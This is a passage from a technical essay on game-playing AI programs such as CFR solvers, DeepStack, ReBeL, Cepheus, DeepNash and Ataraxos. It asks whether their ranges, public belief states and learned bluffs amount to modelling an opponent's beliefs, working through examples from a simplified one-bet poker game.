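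The pseudocode in the full version of Zinkevich and colleagues' paper makes it possible to check this for poker. The procedure walks through the game with five inputs: two nodes, one in each player's tree of information sets; the deal; and two probabilities, one for each player having played to that point. When it updates one player's regrets, it multiplies the difference in that player's payoffs by the other player's probability. Each node where a player acts stores that player's regrets and the running totals needed for the average strategy.

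The caller's state belief affects the bettor's update only indirectly. It affects the caller's regrets, which determine how often he calls, and the bettor's update receives only that calling rate. The calling rate is a poor guide to the belief. In round 2, the caller calls every bet, and the weights give the jack a probability of ½. In round 3, the probability is ⅕ and he would do better to fold, but he still calls every bet because his accumulated regrets still favor calling. So the jack's values for betting and checking are the same in both rounds.

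When training ends, the program can discard the regrets and the weights. What it needs for play is the average strategy, which in the one-bet game approaches a table with three rows:

| Card and situation | Action probabilities |
|---|---|
| King, to act | bet 1, check 0 |
| Jack, to act | bet ⅓, check ⅔ |
| Queen, facing a bet | call ⅔, fold ⅓ |

The first two rows imply the caller's probability of ¼, as before, but the table does not contain it and a program can play without it.

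### Is this recursive reasoning?

Some CFR experts describe it in more psychological terms. In *DeepStack*, Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) present a program that defeated professional players at two-player no-limit hold'em and runs a form of CFR during play. They start from the familiar problem that what an opponent's actions reveal depends on what our own actions have revealed to them. They write that CFR "uses self-play to do recursive reasoning through adapting its strategy against itself".

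The rounds of the one-bet game do resemble recursive reasoning. The caller folds too often, so the bettor bluffs more. The caller then calls more, so the bettor stops bluffing. A person could reach the same conclusions by thinking about what the other player expects, what that player thinks the person expects, and so on. In that sense, CFR produces the results of recursive reasoning.

But a person who reasons like this has to keep track of who believes what about whom, and CFR has no corresponding structure. For the one-bet game it stores six cumulative regrets, whether it has run for two rounds or two billion. Further rounds change the numbers but don't add a level of nesting. The process is recursive because each strategy responds to a strategy that was itself a response. I think Moravčík and colleagues are right about the computation, but their description isn't a reason to attribute second-order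 beliefs to it.

### Learning with an explicit strategy belief

*Fictitious play*, an older method that George Brown proposed in 1951, does contain a belief about the opponent. Each player counts the opponent's past actions, assumes that the opponent will keep choosing them at the same frequencies, and plays the best response. These frequencies are a strategy belief on even the strictest standard, because they are stored, they describe the opponent's behaviour and they determine the player's next action. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the frequencies converge to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games.

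Suppose a bettor using fictitious play has watched the caller in the first two rounds of our example. He called half the time in the first round and every time in the second, so she expects a call with probability ¾. Betting a jack would then earn 1 − 3 × ¾ = −1.25, and checking earns −1, so she checks every jack. CFR, given the same two rounds, bluffs with a quarter of its jacks.

The methods are more closely related than this difference suggests. In the fictitious-play calculation, checking beats betting by a quarter of a chip. Multiplying that by two rounds and by the ½ chance of a jack gives 0.25, which is how much higher the jack's cumulative regret is for checking than for betting. Someone who knew the payoffs and the number of rounds could work backwards from the regrets to the calling rate of ¾, so in this game the regrets contain an implicit strategy belief during training. In a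 larger game, however, an action's regret combines the effects of many decisions by the opponent, and many strategies would produce the same total.

Even fictitious play has no second-order beliefs. The bettor counts calls and folds but does not model what the caller has concluded from her bets. She also wrongly assumes that he plays at fixed frequencies, when he is adjusting to her at the same time. The method still converges in these games, so neither player needs a correct theory of how the other learns.

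Both methods are examples of *uncoupled* learning. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) call a learning process uncoupled if the way a player adjusts does not depend on the other players' payoffs, though it may depend on the player's own payoffs and everyone's strategies. An uncoupled learner can thus respond to what the others do without considering why they do it, which Hart and Mas-Colell note is much harder to observe.

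They prove that this is not always enough. No uncoupled process of a broad, smooth kind is guaranteed to reach equilibrium in every game, even if each game has only one equilibrium. One of their examples has three players, each choosing between two actions and each wanting to differ from the next player in the circle. At equilibrium, everyone chooses each action half the time. A small change in the third player's payoffs would move the first player's equilibrium probability slightly away from ½ and leave the other two players' probabilities where they were. The first player's learning rule doesn't use the third player's payoffs, so it works the same way in both games. It must therefore let the first player stay at the new probability in both, so in the original game it has no tendency to correct a small error. Since the same is true of the other two players, the process cannot reliably settle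 at the equilibrium.

Two-player zero-sum games are among the exceptions. Hart and Mas-Colell note that a player's own payoffs determine the opponent's in these games, so the player already has the missing information. Uncoupledness therefore shows that CFR needs no separate account of what the opponent wants, but not that the opponent's goals are absent from the calculation, since the opponent's payoffs are the player's own with the sign reversed. The payoffs do not, however, determine what the opponent believes.

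Despite the general impossibility result, players in other games don't necessarily have to model each other's minds either. Hart and Mas-Colell's later paper, *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, shows that uncoupled players can find an equilibrium in which no one randomises, if the game has one, by experimenting at random and remembering the last two periods of play.

### Cepheus

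Cepheus, a program from the University of Alberta, is the largest demonstration that a program can play poker from a plain table. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, an extended version of a 2015 article in *Science*. Cepheus plays two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, which has 3.19 × 10¹⁴ information sets, or 1.38 × 10¹³ once equivalent ones are merged. Storing a strategy and its regrets for the merged sets would take 262 terabytes. Compression reduced this to under 11 terabytes, and a cluster of 200 computers ran 1,579 rounds in 68.5 days.

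Bowling and colleagues used a variant called CFR⁺, which resets any negative cumulative regret to zero, so an action that has done badly in the past can return as soon as it becomes useful. In the one-bet game, this would lead the caller to start folding in round 4 instead of round 7. CFR⁺ is also an exception to the advice about averages. The researchers found that the latest strategy was less exploitable than the average, so they kept only the latest. They could do this safely because they measured directly how exploitable the finished strategy was.

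The best possible opponent would win just under one thousandth of a big blind (the game's basic unit of stakes) per hand from Cepheus. Bowling and colleagues calculate that someone who played the perfect counter-strategy for twelve hours a day over seventy years could not be confident of being ahead, so they call the game "essentially" solved.

Cepheus plays the same strategy against all opponents and does not adjust it to exploit their weaknesses. Hyperborean 2009, an earlier poker program, would lose 441 thousandths of a big blind per hand to the opponent best suited to exploit it, but it lost only 19 to Cepheus. Human visitors to the project's website lost more. When Bowling and colleagues sorted the regular players into five groups by skill, the weakest group lost 225 thousandths per hand and the strongest lost 87. Cepheus won more from weaker players because they made more mistakes,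 without estimating how any of them played.

Its table also settles an old argument among poker players about whether the dealer should ever "limp", which means matching the opening stake instead of raising. Players usually advise against limping because a raise might frighten the opponent into folding at once. Cepheus's strategy agrees with the advice, limping 0.06% of the time overall and no more than 0.5% of the time with any hand. But the psychological reason comes from people, since the table contains only the probabilities of folding, calling and raising for each hand.

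## Whose beliefs are in a public belief state?

Cepheus could store its whole strategy because limit hold'em is small for a poker game. Two-player no-limit hold'em, where players may bet any amount up to everything they have, has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, far too many to store in a table. Programs for this game therefore work out part of their strategy during the hand by searching ahead from the current position. The search starts from a description of that position, which includes probabilities for each player's cards because the cards are hidden. These probabilities look much more like an account of what the players believe than a regret table does.

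### Why search needs ranges

A chess program looks some moves ahead and then substitutes an estimated value for the rest of the game. It can do so because a chess position is worth the same however the players reached it.

The same method fails in the one-bet game if the bettor looks one action ahead and values everything after a bet at its equilibrium payoff. With the jack, betting and checking then both earn −1, so the search gives her no reason to prefer one bluffing rate to another. But the −1 for betting depends on the caller calling two times in three. He has reason to do that only if she bluffs one time in three, which is the rate the search was supposed to find.

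The repair is to let the value after a bet depend on how she bets. Let p again be the probability that a bet comes from the jack. If the caller folds, she wins one chip, and if he calls, she wins 2(1 − p) − 2p = 2 − 4p on average. He will choose whichever is lower, so the situation after a bet is worth

V(p) = min(1, 2 − 4p)

to her. If she bluffs at rate b, she bets with probability (1 + b)/2 and otherwise checks a jack and loses one chip. Her average is therefore

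(1 + b)/2 × V(b/(1 + b)) − (1 − b)/2.

For bluffing rates of 0, 1/5, 1/3, 1/2 and 1, this comes to 0, 1/5, 1/3, 1/4 and 0, the same guarantees that the worst-case derivation gave. That derivation was done on the whole game at once, without calculating p. A search that stops at the bet has to be given p, or the reach probabilities used to calculate it, because the value of the rest of the game depends on p.

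Poker players call such a distribution a *range*. A player's range gives the probability of each hand they may hold, given their strategy and the public moves.

### The referee game

Brown and colleagues use an imaginary card game to show how a program can search with ranges. Two players each receive one card from a pack of 52 and take turns to fold, call or raise. In a second version of the game, the players can't see their own cards and only a referee can. On her turn, a player announces how likely she would be to fold, call or raise with each of the 52 cards, which takes 156 probabilities. The referee looks at her actual card and chooses an action for her using the probabilities she announced for that card.

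Everyone hears the announcement and sees the action, so everyone can use Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of both players' cards. At any moment, the public history and 104 probabilities, 52 for each player, describe the whole situation. Nobody has any private information, so a program can in principle search this game as it would search chess. Brown and colleagues point out that the two games are strategically identical if the players of the ordinary game know each other's strategies, since the announcements would then tell them nothing new.

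A *public belief state* consists of the public history and these probabilities. After a bet in the one-bet game, the probabilities are ¾ that the bettor holds the king, ¼ that the bettor holds the jack, and 1 that the caller holds the queen.

These beliefs may not match any player's. The bettor knows her own card. A caller who knows her strategy does give the king a probability of ¾, but only because his own card is public in this game. In Kuhn poker, the public belief state and the players' beliefs differ. Garrido-Merchán supposes that the first player checks every jack and queen and two kings in three, so that after a check the probabilities for her card are 0.375 for the jack, 0.375 for the queen and 0.25 for the king. He calls this the second player's belief, but the second player holds one of those three cards and can rule it out. If he holds the queen, he should give the jack 0.6 and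 the king 0.4, and if he holds the king, he should give the jack and the queen ½ each.

The original three numbers belong to the informed observer, who sees nobody's cards. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) similarly defines a public state as a set of positions that an outside observer cannot tell apart.

A program can still work out second-order beliefs from a public belief state. For each hand the opponent may hold, it rules out every hand of its own that shares a card with that hand and rescales the remaining probabilities. Before any betting in hold'em, the informed observer assigns a probability of 6/1,326, or 0.45%, to the program holding a pair of aces. An opponent who holds one ace should assign 3/1,225, or 0.24%, and an opponent who holds none should assign 6/1,225, or 0.49%. ReBeL's search makes this kind of adjustment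 to estimate the value of each hand the opponent may hold. Meta AI's announcement, *ReBeL* (2020), says that the program "can assess the chances that its poker opponent thinks it has" a pair of aces, which is correct if the opponent knows ReBeL's strategy.

Because the strategies are assumed to be common knowledge, a single distribution can also replace the endless hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs. If everyone knows every strategy, anyone can calculate what a player would believe with any given hand, what that player would expect others to believe, and so on. The program therefore needs no separate entries for the higher levels, but this also means it has no entry that could record an opponent's mistake.

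### How DeepStack faces a bet

DeepStack does not need most of this assumption. Moravčík and colleagues call its method *continual re-solving*. Each time the program has to act, it computes a strategy for the rest of the hand, uses it for one action and then discards it. Between actions, it keeps only its own range and a list of counterfactual values, one for each hand the opponent might hold. Each value is roughly what the opponent could expect to earn with that hand.

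Three rules keep the lists up to date:

- When DeepStack acts, it updates its range by Bayes' rule, using the strategy it has just computed, and replaces the opponent's values with the ones that this strategy gives for the chosen action.
- When new public cards appear, it removes impossible hands from its range and switches to the opponent's values for those cards.
- When the opponent acts, it changes neither list.

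The one-bet game shows why the program can follow the last rule and not use an opponent's bet as evidence about their cards, although a bet is usually the best evidence available. When the program is the caller at equilibrium, a bettor with a king earns 5/3 of a chip on average, because she wins one chip when the program folds and two when it calls. With a jack, she loses one chip on average. The program stores these two values before play begins and still has them after she bets.

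It then looks for a calling rate c at which neither hand can earn more than its stored value. Betting the king earns 1 + c and betting the jack earns 1 − 3c, so it needs

1 + c ≤ 5/3 and 1 − 3c ≤ −1.

The king's condition requires c to be at most ⅔, and the jack's requires it to be at least ⅔, so the program calls two times in three. It sets this frequency without estimating how likely the bettor is to hold either card.

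Knowing the odds would have helped it less than the stored values did. A caller who correctly gives the jack a probability of ¼ has no reason to prefer calling to folding, so he might fold every time, and the bettor could then bluff with every jack. The stored values prevent this by limiting what each hand can gain, however often she bets it.

A distribution over the bettor's cards appears briefly while the program solves this problem. The solver gives her an imaginary choice with each hand. She can stop and collect the stored value, or play on. If she plays on at all at equilibrium, she does so three times as often with the king as with the jack, since otherwise the caller would do better by always calling or never calling. Among the hands that play on, the king and jack therefore have the familiar probabilities of ¾ and ¼. Moravčík and colleagues say that re-solving in effect reconstructs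 a suitable range for the opponent. This range makes the calling rate optimal, whatever the real opponent has been betting, and the program doesn't keep it.

### Is a program's own range a second-order belief?

When DeepStack is the bettor, it records a range of ¾ king and ¼ jack for itself after betting, even if it is holding the jack. DeepStack can see its own card, so this range can't be its belief about that card. The obvious alternative is that the range represents what the opponent believes.

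Facebook AI (2019) encourages this reading in its account of Pluribus, a program that beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em. According to this account, a player's best strategy depends on how her opponents perceive her play. Pluribus therefore tracks how likely it would be to reach the current situation with each possible hand under its own strategy. It computes how it would act with every possible hand, to keep strong hands and bluffs in balance, and then plays the hand it has.

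But a range can also be described without mentioning an opponent. In the one-bet game, kings make up three quarters of the bettor's bets. This is a fact about her own behaviour, and it would be true even if the caller had no beliefs about her hand. DeepStack calculates its own range from its strategy and the public cards, without using anything the opponent does or thinks. Pluribus also does not adapt to its opponents' observed tendencies, according to the same Facebook AI account.

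To be hard to exploit, a program has to consider how the strongest possible opponent would reply to its bet. That opponent would know how often the program bets with each hand and would reply accordingly, so the program needs to know this too. The range is therefore what an observer who knows these frequencies would believe about the program's hand. The actual opponent holds this belief only if it also knows the frequencies.

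DeepStack did once face an informed opponent. To look for weaknesses, Moravčík and colleagues used a program called local best response, which reads its opponent's action probabilities, calculates the resulting range, and picks the action that would do best if nobody bet again. Its belief about DeepStack's cards was the range that DeepStack stored, adjusted for the cards in its own hand. Local best response won more than 3 big blinds per hand from each of three earlier poker programs, but lost at least 0.35 big blinds per hand to DeepStack. DeepStack did not distinguish this program from a human who had never seen its strategy.

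### The opponent's range inside the lookahead

DeepStack does use the opponent's range in one part of its calculation. Its lookahead usually stops at the end of a betting round, and a neural network estimates the value of what would follow. The network receives the pot size, the public cards and both players' ranges, which the program condenses into 1,000 groups of similar hands. It returns a counterfactual value for each hand that each player could hold.

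These ranges follow from the solver's strategies in the current round of regret minimization and change in the next round. Within a round, they are explicit state beliefs because the network's estimates depend on them. They describe a simulated opponent using one of the solver's provisional strategies.

The claim that DeepStack never keeps track of the opponent's range is true of continual re-solving as a method but slightly too strong for the program that played. According to the supplement to Moravčík and colleagues' paper, the program saved time on its first action in each betting round by starting from an estimate of the opponent's range, taken from its last solution in the previous round. If the opponent had already acted in the new round, the program mixed this estimate with a uniform distribution, which preserves the theoretical guarantee. If DeepStack was first to act, it dealt the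 simulated opponent a hand from the estimated range nine times in ten and made that opponent play on. This is faster when the estimate is good, but it loses the guarantee when the estimate is wrong.

DeepStack played 33 professionals from 17 countries in November and December 2016. Over 44,852 hands, it won 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand, or 486 after a correction for luck. Professionals consider 50 a sizeable margin. Eleven players finished the requested 3,000 hands each, and DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant amount. Brown and Sandholm (2017) object that these professionals did not specialise in the two-player game and that nobody had shown that DeepStack could beat the best earlier programs. This is a fair point about DeepStack's strength, but it doesn't affect what the program stored.

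### ReBeL and the unknown state

ReBeL uses public belief states in both training and play. Its search starts at one of these states and runs regret minimization on the next part of the game. Where the lookahead ends, the solver's current strategies imply a new public belief state, and a value network estimates what each possible hand is worth there. ReBeL adds the result of the search to the network's training data, moves to one of these new states and searches again.

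In hold'em, 2,652 of the network's 2,660 inputs are probabilities of private hands, 1,326 for each player. The number of probabilities grows with the number of hidden possibilities, so the approach is impractical for games such as Stratego. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) uses a different method for a version of chess with hidden pieces.

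During self-play, ReBeL supplies both players' strategies, so it can calculate the public belief state exactly. The opponent uses the same probabilities for each player's hand, because it is the same program working from the same state. This is the clearest case in which a public belief state contains an opponent's beliefs.

ReBeL needs a public belief state to begin its search, but it can't calculate the true one against a human because the human's strategy is unknown. The natural solution is to calculate how the opponent should have played and treat the resulting probabilities as correct. Researchers call this *unsafe search*.

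Brown and colleagues use a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors to show what can go wrong. The winner gets two points instead of one, and the loser loses two, whenever either player has chosen Scissors. At equilibrium, each player chooses Rock with probability 0.4, Paper with 0.4 and Scissors with 0.2. Suppose that the opponent has chosen in secret and the program must reply. It runs its solver and gets a very slightly inaccurate strategy for the opponent, such as 0.4002, 0.3999 and 0.1999. Its replies would then earn, on average:

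| Reply | Calculation | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | −0.3999 + 2 × 0.1999 | −0.0001 |
| Paper | 0.4002 − 2 × 0.1999 | 0.0004 |
| Scissors | 2 × 0.3999 − 2 × 0.4002 | −0.0006 |

The search therefore chooses Paper every time. An opponent who knows how the program works will choose Scissors and win two points in every game. (Brown and colleagues' own figures are 0.4001, 0.3999 and 0.2, at which Rock does as well as Paper, but their argument doesn't depend on this.)

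A more accurate solver would not fix the problem. If it found exactly 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, all three replies would earn zero, and the search could still return Paper every time. The caller who knew that the jack had a probability of ¼ had the same problem. A player can use a belief about the opponent to find the best replies, but an equilibrium player also has to mix those replies so that the opponent can't gain by changing strategy.

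### Two ways to search safely

*Safe search* guarantees that the new strategy leaves the opponent no better off than the old one did, however they play. Libratus used a method similar to DeepStack's, in which the simulated opponent may take an alternative payoff instead of entering the part of the game the program is solving. Brown and Sandholm compared safe and unsafe search on smaller versions of poker, where they could measure exploitability exactly. A safe search at the last betting round cut exploitability to less than a quarter of its level without search in every game. Unsafe search did even better in one game, but in another it made the program nearly ten times as exploitable as it was without search.

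However, unsafe search often works well in practice and needs less preparation. Libratus used it once, when it first reached the third betting round, and searched safely after that. It could therefore rely on a state belief that assumed a particular opponent strategy, then stop relying on that assumption later in the same hand. Libratus won by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

Brown and colleagues found a different remedy for ReBeL. The program picks a round of the solving process at random and assumes that everyone is using the strategies from that round, instead of always using the beliefs from the solver's final answer. In the modified Rock-Paper-Scissors, it may still play only Rock in a given game, as long as it does so with 40% probability.

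A simplified version for the one-bet game shows how a random belief can produce the right behaviour. The program plays the caller against a simulated bettor, who starts by choosing each action half the time and then updates her strategy by regret matching. In each round, the caller makes the best reply to the probability of a jack implied by the bettor's current strategy.

| Round | Share of jacks she bets | Probability of a jack after a bet | Caller's best reply |
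|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | Call |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | Fold |
| 3 | 75% | 43% | Call |
| 4 | 50% | 33% | Call |
| 5 | 30% | 23% | Fold |
| 6 | 65% | 39% | Call |
| 7 | 50% | 33% | Call |
| 8 | 36% | 27% | Call |
| 9 | 20% | 17% | Fold |

(In round 1 she also bets only half her kings, so a bet reveals nothing.) The caller calls in six of the nine rounds, so a program that picks one of the nine at random and acts on the belief from that round will call with probability ⅔, the equilibrium rate. The exact match after nine rounds is luck, but the proportion approaches ⅔ with more rounds. An opponent who knows the whole procedure gains no advantage, because they don't know which round the program picked.

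None of the nine probabilities in the table is 25%, the correct figure against an equilibrium bettor. If the program picks round 2, it folds as though the bettor never bluffed, and if it picks round 1, it calls as though she bluffed as often as she bet a king. These probabilities are explicit state beliefs that determine what the program does, but the program isn't designed to make them as accurate as possible. Only its average behaviour over many random picks has to be right. It would be strange to treat the number from any one round as ReBeL's estimate of the opponent's cards, and even stranger to treat it as an estimate of what the opponent thinks.

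Researchers are still looking for ways to search without trusting a belief about the opponent. Kubicek and colleagues warn that any fixed belief about an opponent's earlier decisions can lead to highly exploitable play. As a further protection, they suggest penalizing the search for moving away from the strategy the program had before it. They prove that the search can change this earlier strategy less when the penalty is stronger and when the strategy was less exploitable to begin with. The penalty works even when the search assumes the opponent plays a fixed strategy, although in the worst case such a search can still make the program more exploitable over the whole game.

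### What ReBeL's results add

In its 2020 evaluation, ReBeL played 7,500 hands against Dong Kim, who had lost less to Libratus than any of the other three professionals. ReBeL beat him by 165 thousandths of a big blind per hand after a correction for luck, with a standard error of 69. Libratus had beaten him by 29, with an estimated error of 78, so the ranges overlap too much to rank the programs. Still, ReBeL beat a leading professional while assuming a strategy for him that he almost certainly wasn't using.

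Another experiment tested which public belief states the value network had to be trained on. Brown and colleagues used a shortened form of hold'em in which betting starts in the third round. When ReBeL trained on the public belief states that arose in self-play, it became about as hard to exploit as a strategy from 125 rounds of regret minimization on the full game. A network trained on random public belief states learned nothing useful. Brown and colleagues compare this to learning Go from boards with randomly placed stones, since most random ranges never arise in real play.

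DeepStack's networks learned from artificially generated ranges, but Moravčík and colleagues generated them with a procedure that accounted for the strength of each hand, and grouped similar hands to simplify the input. A network therefore doesn't have to learn from games, but the failure of random beliefs suggests that ReBeL's network depended on training on ranges that reasonable strategies produce. ReBeL beat Kim even though none of its network's training examples recorded what a human player believed.

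### What changes when the opponent is wrong?

We can test whether these programs represent an opponent's beliefs by changing the program's numbers and the opponent's beliefs separately. For example, a program might begin its search as the caller after a bet, with a public belief state that gives a ¼ probability that the bettor holds the jack. If an engineer changes the ¼ to ½, the search will call every time, and if the engineer changes it to zero, the search will fold every time. The program therefore uses this number, so the number meets the explicit-variable standard as a state belief.

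The opponent's beliefs can also vary while the program stays the same. When the program is the bettor, its opponent may be sure that it never bluffs, sure that it always does, or perfectly informed. DeepStack's range after a bet is ¾ king and ¼ jack in all three cases. ReBeL's public belief state is also the same in all three, and so are the values its network calculates from that state. A real opponent's beliefs can affect either program's calculations only through the opponent's actions.

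Even then, neither program infers the opponent's belief from the action. DeepStack changes neither of its lists when the opponent acts, although the action determines which part of the game DeepStack solves next. ReBeL updates its probabilities for the opponent's cards, but it does so using the strategy it assumed for the opponent.

Suppose a bettor wrongly believes that the program will fold to any bet, so she bets every jack as well as every king. After a bet, the true probability of a jack is ½. A program that assumes equilibrium play will still calculate it as ¼, even after ten thousand such bets. It will keep calling two-thirds of the time and losing an average of a third of a chip per hand. A caller who knew what she believed could call every time and break even.

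## What do self-play agents without public belief states model?

Sokota and colleagues point out that a range has 1,326 entries in Texas hold'em but would need more than 10³³ in Stratego. At four bytes per entry, storing the Stratego range would take about 20 billion billion times the 262 terabytes that Cepheus would have needed without compression.

The strongest programs for games with this much hidden information use *self-play reinforcement learning*. A neural network plays against itself and becomes more likely to choose the actions that led to better results. Such a network can learn to bluff without a range for either player.

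### Learning to bluff from wins and losses

A *policy network* takes in what a player has observed and returns a probability for each action. Suppose a network is learning to play the bettor in the one-bet game, and its expected result with the jack is a loss of one chip. If it bets the jack and the caller folds, it wins one chip, which is two better than expected, so training makes the bet more likely. If the caller calls, it loses two chips, which is one worse than expected, so training makes the bet less likely, by about half as much.

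These adjustments cancel out when the caller calls two times in three. If he calls less often, the network learns to bluff more, and if he calls more often, it learns to bluff less. Each adjustment depends on the bettor's card, action and payoff, not on the caller's reasons for folding.

The caller is learning in the same way, so the two strategies tend to cycle around the equilibrium without settling. Developers dampen this with *regularisation*, a penalty for moving too far from some reference strategy, such as random play. In the one-bet game, if each player's penalty is 0.1 times a standard measure of distance from random play, the strategies balance at a bluffing rate of 37% and a calling rate of 68%. Reducing the weight to 0.01 gives 34% and 67%, which is very close to equilibrium. Ataraxos's training follows the same principle, starting with strong penalties and large adjustments and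 reducing both over time.

### Does bluffing belong to the game or the algorithm?

*Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg, 2025) compares the bluffs of an agent that used CFR with those of a *deep Q-network*, or DQN. A DQN is a neural network that estimates how much each action will eventually earn, so that the agent can take the action with the highest estimate. The agents played a 52-card version of Leduc hold'em, in which each player has one private card and the dealer reveals one public card between two rounds of betting. They trained against each other for 100,000 games and then played another 100,000 for the analysis.

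The researchers counted bluffs in two ways. The simpler method counted any raise with an unpaired card below a ten as a bluff. This definition is broad, because eight of the thirteen ranks are below ten. Before the public card appears, a player with a nine is ahead of at least 28 of the other 51 cards, so raising with it may be an ordinary bet on a better-than-average card. By this count, CFR's bluffs were most common with sevens, eights and nines.

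The second method starts from a formal definition of a bluff as a raise with a hand weaker than the opponent would expect after seeing the raise, when raising earns more than checking or calling. Calculating the opponent's expectation took too much computation, so the researchers used the hands with which agents had actually raised in similar situations. A hand usually counted as misleadingly weak if it was more than half a standard deviation below the average of these. This replaced the opponent's belief with data on how the agents raised. Some raises will almost always fall below such a cutoff. If the hand strengths followed a normal distribution, 31% would, whatever the agent's reasons for raising.

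CFR attempted more bluffs than the DQN by both counts. These are total numbers, however, and CFR always sat in the same seat, so it may simply have had more opportunities. The success rates, meaning how often the opponent folded at once, were similar:

| Agent | Success rate, simple count | Success rate, statistical count |
|---|---|---|
| CFR | 36% | 37% |
| DQN | 34% | 39% |

Začiragić and colleagues conclude that bluffing is "an essential aspect of the game, not of the algorithm". But an agent's success rate is its opponent's folding rate, so the similar success rates mean that the two agents folded about equally often. In the one-bet game at equilibrium, a bluff succeeds one time in three no matter how often the bettor bluffs, because the stakes determine how often the caller should fold.

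The agents also learned from each other, which makes it hard to separate the game's influence from their influence on each other. The researchers modified CFR to train against the DQN instead of itself, and they acknowledge the training was too short to guarantee equilibrium play. A better test would train the agents separately and then measure their bluffing against the same set of opponents, preferably in several games.

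The experiment does show that two very different methods can learn to raise with weak cards. The broader claim that bluffing is essential is mathematically true of some games. In the one-bet game, a bettor who never bluffs gives up her guaranteed third of a chip. But the claim isn't true for every player in every poker game, since the first player in Kuhn poker has an equilibrium strategy without bluffing.

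### DeepNash and the Scout

DeepMind's DeepNash was the first program to play Stratego at an expert level using self-play. In *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information*, Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022) describe it as "model-free" and explain that it does not explicitly model the opponent's hidden pieces. It also uses no search. Its training method, Regularised Nash Dynamics, steers the network towards an equilibrium.

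DeepNash nevertheless learned to bluff. In one game, it used a Scout, one of the weakest pieces, to chase a Colonel that its human opponent had already revealed. The opponent decided that the unknown piece was probably the Marshal, the strongest piece. He tried to lure it into an ambush by his Spy, which can capture a Marshal, but lost the Spy.

Perolat and colleagues explain this move by what the human believed. This is reasonable, since people do reason this way about unknown pieces. But DeepNash could have learned the move without representing those beliefs. If strong pieces often chase Colonels in self-play, opponents will learn to treat an unknown pursuer as a strong piece. Chasing with a Scout will then sometimes win games, and training will make it more common. The Scout is like the jack in the one-bet game, except that the reward comes at the end of a game that may last hundreds of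 moves.

DeepNash also learned to trade pieces for information. In another game, it gave up a Major, a Colonel and other pieces to locate the opponent's Marshal, General, one Colonel and two Majors, while keeping its own key pieces hidden. Despite having lost more material, it estimated its chance of winning at 70%, and it won. To make such an estimate, the network must take account of which pieces each side has revealed. This information is public, and the network can use it without estimating what the opponent has concluded about the hidden pieces.

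DeepNash won 84% of its games against human players on Gravon, a Stratego website. Sokota and colleagues point out that most strong players had already left the site. They add that DeepNash's opponents did not know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness to exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost nine, and it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it faced.

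### How Ataraxos forms a belief about hidden pieces

Ataraxos adds its belief network and search to the same kind of self-play. Its main network, the move network, is a *policy–value network*, which gives the probabilities of choosing each legal move and of winning, losing and drawing. During training, the program compares its predictions with later predictions and final results, and makes moves more likely if they turned out better than expected. The move network and the setup network trained together on 163 million games.

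Sokota and colleagues avoided listing all 10³³ arrangements by having the belief network predict the hidden pieces one at a time. The network gives probabilities for the first piece, such as 10% for a Miner and 20% for a Scout. The program draws one type from these probabilities, and the network uses the result to predict the next piece. Once the Marshal has been placed on one square, for example, the network can rule out a Marshal elsewhere. Repeating this for every hidden piece produces a complete arrangement, so the program can draw likely arrangements.

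If there are 25 legal moves, the search draws about 40 arrangements and tries every move with each of them, giving 1,000 simulated continuations. Each continuation starts with the move being tested, and the move network plays the next 39 moves for both sides. The program then averages the network's predictions at the end of each move's continuations to give that move a value q between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win).

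Ataraxos doesn't simply play the move with the highest value. If the move network would choose a move with probability m, and random play would choose it with probability r, the search gives it a probability proportional to

[e^q × r^0.002 × m^0.02]^(1/0.022).

Suppose two moves have the same m and the same r, but one has a value 0.02 higher, which corresponds to a chance of winning one percentage point higher and a chance of losing one point lower. The search makes the better move about two and a half times as likely as the other, so it shifts the existing mixture of moves instead of replacing it.

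Keeping close to the earlier mixture was essential. In tests against a fixed opponent, the full search raised Ataraxos's Elo rating, a standard measure of playing strength, from 2095 without search to 2218. When the term for the move network's own choices was removed, search lowered the rating to 1733. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search was then exploiting peculiarities of the move network that other opponents did not share. Unsafe search in poker carries a similar danger, because the program relies too much on its assumptions about the opponent.

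### Whose play does the belief assume?

Because the belief network learns only from self-play, its probabilities estimate where the pieces would be if the opponent arranged and moved them as Ataraxos does. Like the belief ReBeL uses against a human, this is a state belief that depends on an assumed strategy.

If a particular player always put his Marshal on the left, Ataraxos would not learn this from playing him. To help the network handle human positions that rarely arise in self-play, Sokota and colleagues trained it with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network so that it doesn't rely too heavily on a few details. This makes the network's predictions more robust but doesn't teach it how humans play.

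Ataraxos's strength also depends less on its state belief than one might expect. Replacing the learned belief with one that assumed random play lowered the rating from 2218 to 2148, still above the 2095 without search. The uncertainty ranges for the ratings with the two beliefs overlap slightly, so the difference isn't certain.

Sokota and colleagues describe Barrage Stratego, a version with eight pieces per player, as requiring more bluffing and risk than the full game. Their belief network was still training when the matches began, so the policy network played the first three matches without it and without search. It beat three of the world's top four players, including the highest-ranked, Pim Niemeijer, by 26 wins to 21 with three draws. With the belief network and search, the program later beat Niemeijer by 31 to 14 with five draws, even though he knew a good deal about its style by then.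 The explicit belief and the search therefore probably helped, but the program could beat leading players at a bluffing game without them.

### Does anything represent the opponent's view of Ataraxos?

The belief network covers only the opponent's pieces. When the search simulates further play, the move network also plays the opponent's side, using only the information the opponent would have. The simulated opponent can therefore fall for a bluff, although the search never calculates what that opponent believes.

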